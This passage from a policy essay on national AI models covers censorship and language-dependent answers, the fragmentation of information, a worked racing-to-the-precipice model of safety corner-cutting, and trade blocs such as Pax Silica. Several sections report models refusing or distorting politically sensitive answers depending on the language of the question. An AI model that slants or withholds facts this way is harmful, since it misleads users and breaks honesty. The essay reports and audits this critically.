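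The Iranian case is more worrying. In March 2025 Iran announced a national AI platform, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost all connection to the global internet. Sanctions might be one reason for that design. But *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in 2026 Iran imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown Freedom House has ever recorded. During such a shutdown, a domestic chatbot could be the only one most Iranians could reach.

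Researchers have found direct evidence of political censorship in a few models from outside China. Colville and colleagues report that Indian companies' models, built on DeepSeek, refused questions about the democratic record of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. They also asked a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen about Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen. Its English answer gave the facts, but its Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable. These tests were small and qualitative, and they don't show whether a government ordered the censorship or the developers censored themselves.

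The same report warns that a national model can carry a foreign government's censorship, a danger that advocates of sovereignty seldom mention. Japan's economy ministry gave 100 million yen (about $647,000) to Abeja, a company that builds Japanese-language models on Qwen. When the researchers asked one of these models in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it replied in one case that it was inclined to support "the official position of the Chinese government". They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of such influence. A government that fine-tunes a foreign model to gain independence therefore needs to check whether the model still reflects another government's political positions.

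### Whether national models divide people

Models from different countries answer some political questions differently. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, Chinese models reframed 12.9 per cent of answers and the others 4 per cent. But the gap was much smaller with a second AI judge, and with only nine models it may partly be due to chance. The language of the question had a clearer effect. Models reframed 16 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 per cent of answers to English ones, and every model did so more often in Chinese.

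People who use the same model may therefore already receive different accounts depending on the language they ask in. An extreme example is NurAI, a Malaysian model built on DeepSeek for Muslim users in Malaysia and Indonesia. When Colville and colleagues asked it who owned an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, its answer depended on the language of the question. National models may widen such divisions, but many would remain even if national models were eliminated.

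People are also unlikely to use only their own country's model. Developers already build on foreign ones. In the first half of 2025, Qwen was the basis for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria build on Chinese models, and a Russian research firm estimated that Chinese models were the most widely deployed in Russia. Ordinary users have a reason to use foreign models too, since most of the national models in the Seoul study were less accurate about their own countries than GPT-4o was.

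Colville and colleagues think that the spread of Chinese models will fragment the world's information into local versions of "truth". This would happen if developers in each country adapted the models to their own government's line, as the Emirati example suggests they might. Without such adaptation, the spread of one country's models looks more like concentration. Measuring how far fragmentation has gone would require data on which chatbots people consult about politics, and developers' downloads are a poor guide to that.

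The fragmentation argument is much stronger where a government blocks the alternatives to its national model. Freedom House (2026) says that the most repressive governments have long tried to cut their people off from the global internet, and that these efforts have recently accelerated. A censored national model can then fill the gap. In Switzerland, by contrast, anyone who distrusts Apertus can use a foreign chatbot. Open countries still face a milder risk, because people may get a national model by default through a school or a government website. For example, Zetrix, the company behind NurAI, runs Malaysia's online government services and hopes that public bodies will adopt the model.

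Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, argues that authoritarian governments spread arguments for separation as well as the technology. He studied Russia and found three recurring narratives: AI is a tool of global domination, Western AI is a cultural threat, and AI makes the state efficient. He explains their influence with "reflexive control", a Soviet strategic concept in which one side steers another's decisions by shaping how it sees the situation. He thinks that as these narratives circulate, they push even democracies towards policies centred on sovereignty and security.

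This is a useful warning about appeals to cultural threat, but such influence is hard to test. Democracies also have their own reasons to want sovereignty. Hogarth reached a similar position in 2018 through worries about tax, jobs and foreign takeovers, and the Fable 5 shutdown gave American allies a reason unrelated to Russia. Asmolov himself hopes that recognising reflexive control will help people distinguish developing countries' legitimate concerns from authoritarian influence.

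### Fragmentation or pluralism

Defenders of national models reply that there is no neutral, shared model for them to divide. The *Nature* study supports them, since it found that Chinese state media had influenced American models. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from public training datasets. Within the English-language state media they collected, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump came largely because independent publishers began blocking web crawlers, while most controlled ones did not.

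The 93 per cent figure should be read with care, because state media of every kind made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, and the researchers applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The problem is more serious in small languages. State media supply 17.8 per cent of the web text in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, and more than half of the state media text in each language comes from controlled outlets. A foreign company with no connection to a government could pass on that government's views by training on this text without checking it.

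A related reply is that reliance on a few American models imposes one country's outlook on everyone else. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. In the mostly English data behind three open models, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those in the models' answers. Widely used training data therefore carries an outlook, but building a model in another country may not change it. One of the three models, Falcon 2, comes from Abu Dhabi, and its data also leans left.

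National models from democracies could add variety, but how much depends on their training data. Apertus shares two large training datasets with OLMo 3, an American model. Its greater contribution may be that outsiders can inspect its training data, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Disagreement between models is useful to people who can freely compare them, as it is between newspapers, but it becomes fragmentation when a government lets people see only one side.

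### Telling adaptation from censorship

Governments can present censorship as respect for local culture, and the same model can combine local knowledge with censorship. An article in Just Security cites an experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, in which DeepSeek's chatbot contained more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed it more aggressively.

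The method used by Liu and colleagues would make a good public test. A model that reflects a general cultural dislike of street protest should refuse to help organise a protest in Ottawa as often as one in Bangkok. If it refuses only for protests in its own country, the refusals probably protect a government. Auditors could also ask the same factual question in several languages, such as whether guards abused prisoners in Yemen. The answer should not differ between Arabic and English, though advice on family life may reasonably vary with the audience.

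Some cases, such as NurAI, will remain hard to judge. When a user who identified as LGBT asked how to protect their rights, the chatbot replied that such actions were "not permissible according to Islamic teachings" and recommended repentance. Someone who chooses an openly religious assistant may want religious advice. But the answer also listed rights to education, work, healthcare and safety while omitting free expression and protest, which is harder to excuse as cultural adaptation. The same answer would be even worse from a chatbot that people had to use to reach a public service.

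Public funding doesn't have to lead to political control. The database that Li and colleagues used rates state media separately on funding, ownership and editorial control, and it classes many publicly funded broadcasters as independent. A national model could have similar independence, with a board that ministers can't dismiss and a published record of every government request to change its answers. An article in Just Security recommends human rights assessments, openness and consultation with civil society. It also recommends that companies helping governments build these systems check for abuses, which would apply to the Nvidia subsidiary funding further work on a Thai model. Colville and colleagues would require anyone offering an AI product to disclose which model it is built on, so Abeja's customers, for instance, would know that it uses Qwen.

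The governments most likely to censor are also the least likely to adopt these safeguards. Outsiders can still audit any model they can access, and they can keep testing an open-weight model even if its developer objects. But an audit published abroad does little to help people who can't read it or try another chatbot, so the most valuable safeguard is for governments not to block foreign models and websites.

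## Whether more developers make safety harder to coordinate

If many governments fund their own developers, the developers might cut corners on safety to beat one another. Governments might also find it harder to agree on common safety rules and to check that everyone follows them. Critics often treat these two worries as one, but a developer only causes a race if it has some chance of winning, while any government can refuse to sign a treaty, even if its developer has no chance.

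### A mathematical model of the race

The best-known version of the racing argument comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

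A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/μ. It also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

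s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table sets μ and e to 1. Its last column covers the case where every team knows every other team's capability.

| Teams | Safety level, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
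|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 83% | 86% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts, but their pattern is more informative. When capabilities are unknown, a third team adds 17 percentage points of risk, while a sixth adds only about 3. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula multiplies the two. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 1, so a friendly newcomer should add less risk than a hostile one.

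Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when developers know more about each other's capabilities. Inspectors who publish how capable each developer is could therefore intensify the race. They would do better to check safety precautions and keep capabilities confidential.

More teams can even reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This exception holds only when μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than risk-taking.

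### Whether national developers are in the race

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so all teams start with an equal chance, but real national developers do not. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a UN scientific panel, which estimated that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else.

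The race model itself implies that a distant laggard is harmless. Dropping every precaution improves a team's score by at most 1, so a team whose capability is more than 1 below the leader's cannot win. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so adding a developer in tenth place does not affect it.

Critics of AI nationalism therefore can't argue both that a national model lags hopelessly and wastes public money, and that the same model may be dangerous as a competitor, because a model that far behind isn't one of the n teams. Talk of an arms race may also mislead smaller countries. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) calls the metaphor "actively harmful" to middle powers because it makes their interest in AI look like a matter of choosing a side.

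The racing argument does apply to a coalition rich enough to reach the frontier, such as the project that Leicht estimates would cost $500 billion. The added danger depends on whether the competitors are counted as countries or companies. Among countries, the coalition would be the third competitor, which raises the risk in the table from 50 to 67 per cent. Several companies are already racing in the United States alone, and adding a sixth competitor raises the risk from 80 to 83 per cent. Counting companies seems closer to how AI development works now, though it would be less so if governments took over their leading laboratories, as Hogarth thought they might.

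Even a developer too far behind to add to a race between the leaders could make it harder for them to agree to slow down. If Washington and Beijing slowed down, their lead would shrink, and a developer outside the agreement could catch up if it had enough chips. Each government would know this in advance and might refuse to sign. Switzerland's public supercomputer is probably too small to raise this concern, but a coalition with 3 million chips would be large enough.

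### What a lagging developer can still do

A developer can release a model's weights without leading the field, but it can't take them back, and users can fine-tune away its safeguards. The danger depends on whether the model can do something harmful that other free models can't. At present it usually can't, because capable alternatives already exist. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are available at very low cost. The risk would grow if the leading companies stopped releasing their weights for safety reasons and a publicly funded laboratory continued to release its own. This is close to what some supporters of national models want, since they see such a laboratory as insurance against the companies withholding their models.

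Small developers may also test less thoroughly. The Seoul study found that fine-tuned versions of Llama were less safe than the original, which is a good reason to require testing. But the harm falls mainly on the people who use those models, and it doesn't pressure other developers to be careless. Large developers don't set a reassuring standard either. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private meeting of AI policy experts in July 2026 complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally. One cited a breach of internal data at Hugging Face by OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models.

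More developers would also complicate the rules. If developers had to inspect one another, each pair would need its own arrangement, so two developers would need one and five would need ten. A common inspector would avoid most of these arrangements, but the parties would still have to agree on what to report. Even New York and California have had to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

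Countries don't need their own model to take part in international talks on AI governance. All 193 members of the United Nations could join its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, though few of them have a sizeable developer. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. National ambition evidently competes with safety for attention, though a poor country may want more AI capacity without wanting a national model. An agreement limited to the most powerful systems would need far fewer signatories. One between the United States and China alone could cover most of the relevant computing power, and countries such as Switzerland and Thailand are not to blame for those two failing to agree.

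### Trade, trust and the "sovereignty trap"

AI nationalism could also damage cooperation indirectly, by making governments trust one another less. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who directs a research centre on digital trade, makes this case from trade law in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025). Beggar-thy-neighbour policies benefit one country at others' expense, and economists first used the phrase for the tariffs and currency manipulation of the Great Depression. Aaronson sees a modern version in policies that shut foreigners out of the things needed to build AI. For example, the European Union reserves its subsidised "AI factories" for European users. Such rules may breach the principle that states should not discriminate between foreign and domestic firms.

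Aaronson's main example is the United States, which has restricted China's access to chips, data and investment and pressed its allies to do the same. China has retaliated. A 2022 directive required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027. Aaronson also thinks US policy looks inconsistent because it denies these things to China but supplies them to other authoritarian states, such as Saudi Arabia.

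Aaronson documents the retaliation well. It is plausible but less certain that trade disputes weaken cooperation on safety, and she says only that these policies "could reduce trust among nations". American and Chinese officials kept meeting about AI while the chip controls tightened, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution unanimously.

Her argument also applies to fewer countries than the title suggests. She says most countries haven't adopted AI nationalist policies, and that those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI. She attributes the damage to excluding foreigners, but a government can fund a model without excluding anyone. Japan, for example, has opened its data-sharing scheme to foreign companies.

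Aaronson disagrees with the race model. She believes that "more AI competition will lead to better AI", partly because foreign rivals might compete to be more trustworthy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that competition usually makes AI more dangerous. Both could be right about different markets. Customers can reward a trustworthy product if they can recognise one and if its failures are small enough to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single decisive winner, after which customers cannot switch suppliers.

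Exclusion can also spread. *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (Center for Data Innovation, 2025) cites a survey of the British AI industry in which some firms wanted sovereign capabilities because they feared American protectionism. The think tank warns of a spiral in which each side's protectionism justifies the other's. The warning is fair, but the British firms' fear looks quite reasonable since the Fable 5 order, and Washington is better placed than London to stop the spiral.

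*The sovereignty trap*, a 2024 essay from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, is more about the idea of sovereignty itself. It describes three traps: sovereign systems don't encourage collaboration, they leave governments as the sole guarantors of rights, and governments can turn them into weapons. The first is the one that affects safety. AI's risks cross borders, so the essay argues that national rules written in the name of sovereignty may undermine collective ones.

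The argument rests on the history of the internet. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations that treated internet policy as the sovereign right of states. Under the code, technical experts and civil society groups, who had helped run the internet from the start, would have lost influence to governments. DFRLab fears that democracies make this position more respectable when they talk about sovereign AI.

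This is a good objection to governments that reject outside scrutiny of their AI, but a poor argument against a country owning a model, because that model can be as open to foreign inspection as Apertus is. Governments can also resist scrutiny without appealing to sovereignty.

### Two blocs

Governments have been sorting themselves into groups since late 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The experts at the July meeting thought the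 organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with seven countries and a non-binding declaration. It had 24 signatories, including the European Union, after a summit in June 2026, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August. It covers supply chains for minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that ten members signed a further declaration in November to protect those supply chains and set up five working groups. The initiative does not include safety rules and may even discourage them. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

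In principle, blocs could make coordination easier, because two negotiators can reach a deal faster than fifty. But neither of these blocs merges any developers. American companies still compete with one another inside Pax Silica, so in the race model n stays the same, while enmity may well rise. In August, Reuters reported a draft letter from the US State Department telling partners that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether the letter was sent. Kazakhstan is the most exposed to such a rule, since Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* identifies it as the only country in both groups. Brookings notes that the draft never names China, and that its wording could also cover an independent project by America's allies.

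Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, presents it as a remedy for AI nationalism. In Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), he argues that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to duplicate one another's investments. It does lead to duplication, but he said this in the same month that his own government issued the Fable 5 order.

Pax Silica might unintentionally help with safety coordination. It plans to track shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean suggests that real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. An agreement to limit very large training runs would need similar records of where the chips are. China would be unlikely to trust records kept by the US government, so a neutral body would have to hold them.

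The two sides agree more about what the risks are than about who should manage them. Participants at the July meeting noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Both governments could cooperate on this without leaving their blocs.

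### Middle powers and joint projects

Hogarth hoped that stronger middle powers would earn a say in global rules, and Brookings partly supports this hope. American AI depends on lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, so those countries have bargaining power if they act together. But that power comes from their factories rather than from national chatbots. The Dutch government, for example, had no frontier model when it affected the AI race in 2023 by restricting exports of chipmaking machines.

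Governments may also use their influence for purposes other than safety. After the Fable 5 order, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The request is understandable, but granting it would not make those models safer.

A more fundamental reply is that having fewer developers concentrates power. With a single team and μ and e at 1, the race model's formula gives perfect safety, so the model, taken literally, implies that a monopoly is best. It leaves out what the monopolist might do with a working AI, and the billions of people who belong to no team. A government could reasonably accept some extra risk of an accident to avoid depending on two foreign powers. How much risk it should accept is a question of values, which the race model can't settle.

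This reply leaves defenders of national models with the same dilemma as the critics, because a model too weak to worsen the race is also too weak to break the American and Chinese duopoly. Such a model can give a country a fallback, but only something like Leicht's coalition would challenge the duopoly, and that is the project most likely to intensify the race.

Joint projects might make coordination easier. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number, and a merger should also reduce enmity. If two of five equal teams merged, the chance of disaster in the simplest case would fall from 80 to 75 per cent. But this works only for teams that were already racing. If ten laggards merged, they could become a serious competitor and so increase the number of racers.

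The project Brookings proposes largely avoids this problem because it doesn't aim to match the frontier. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power and testing, then build their own applications for places such as hospitals, power grids and factories. The project could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project on AI for robots and industry that has 44 investors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the members would still be subject to American export controls.

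Brookings acknowledges how such projects can fail. Airbus worked because one company was responsible for building aircraft and had customers committed to buying them. Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing initiative, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. Brookings would also let members keep their national projects and their partnerships with American or Chinese firms. That would make members easier to recruit, but the number of developers might not fall.

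Shared testing is the part of the plan that would most clearly improve safety. It would let a small country check the models it imports without training its own, and governments could start on it before they agreed on who should build what. The plan would also reduce the number of developers only if members closed their competing national projects when they joined, and few governments would find that easy to justify to their citizens.
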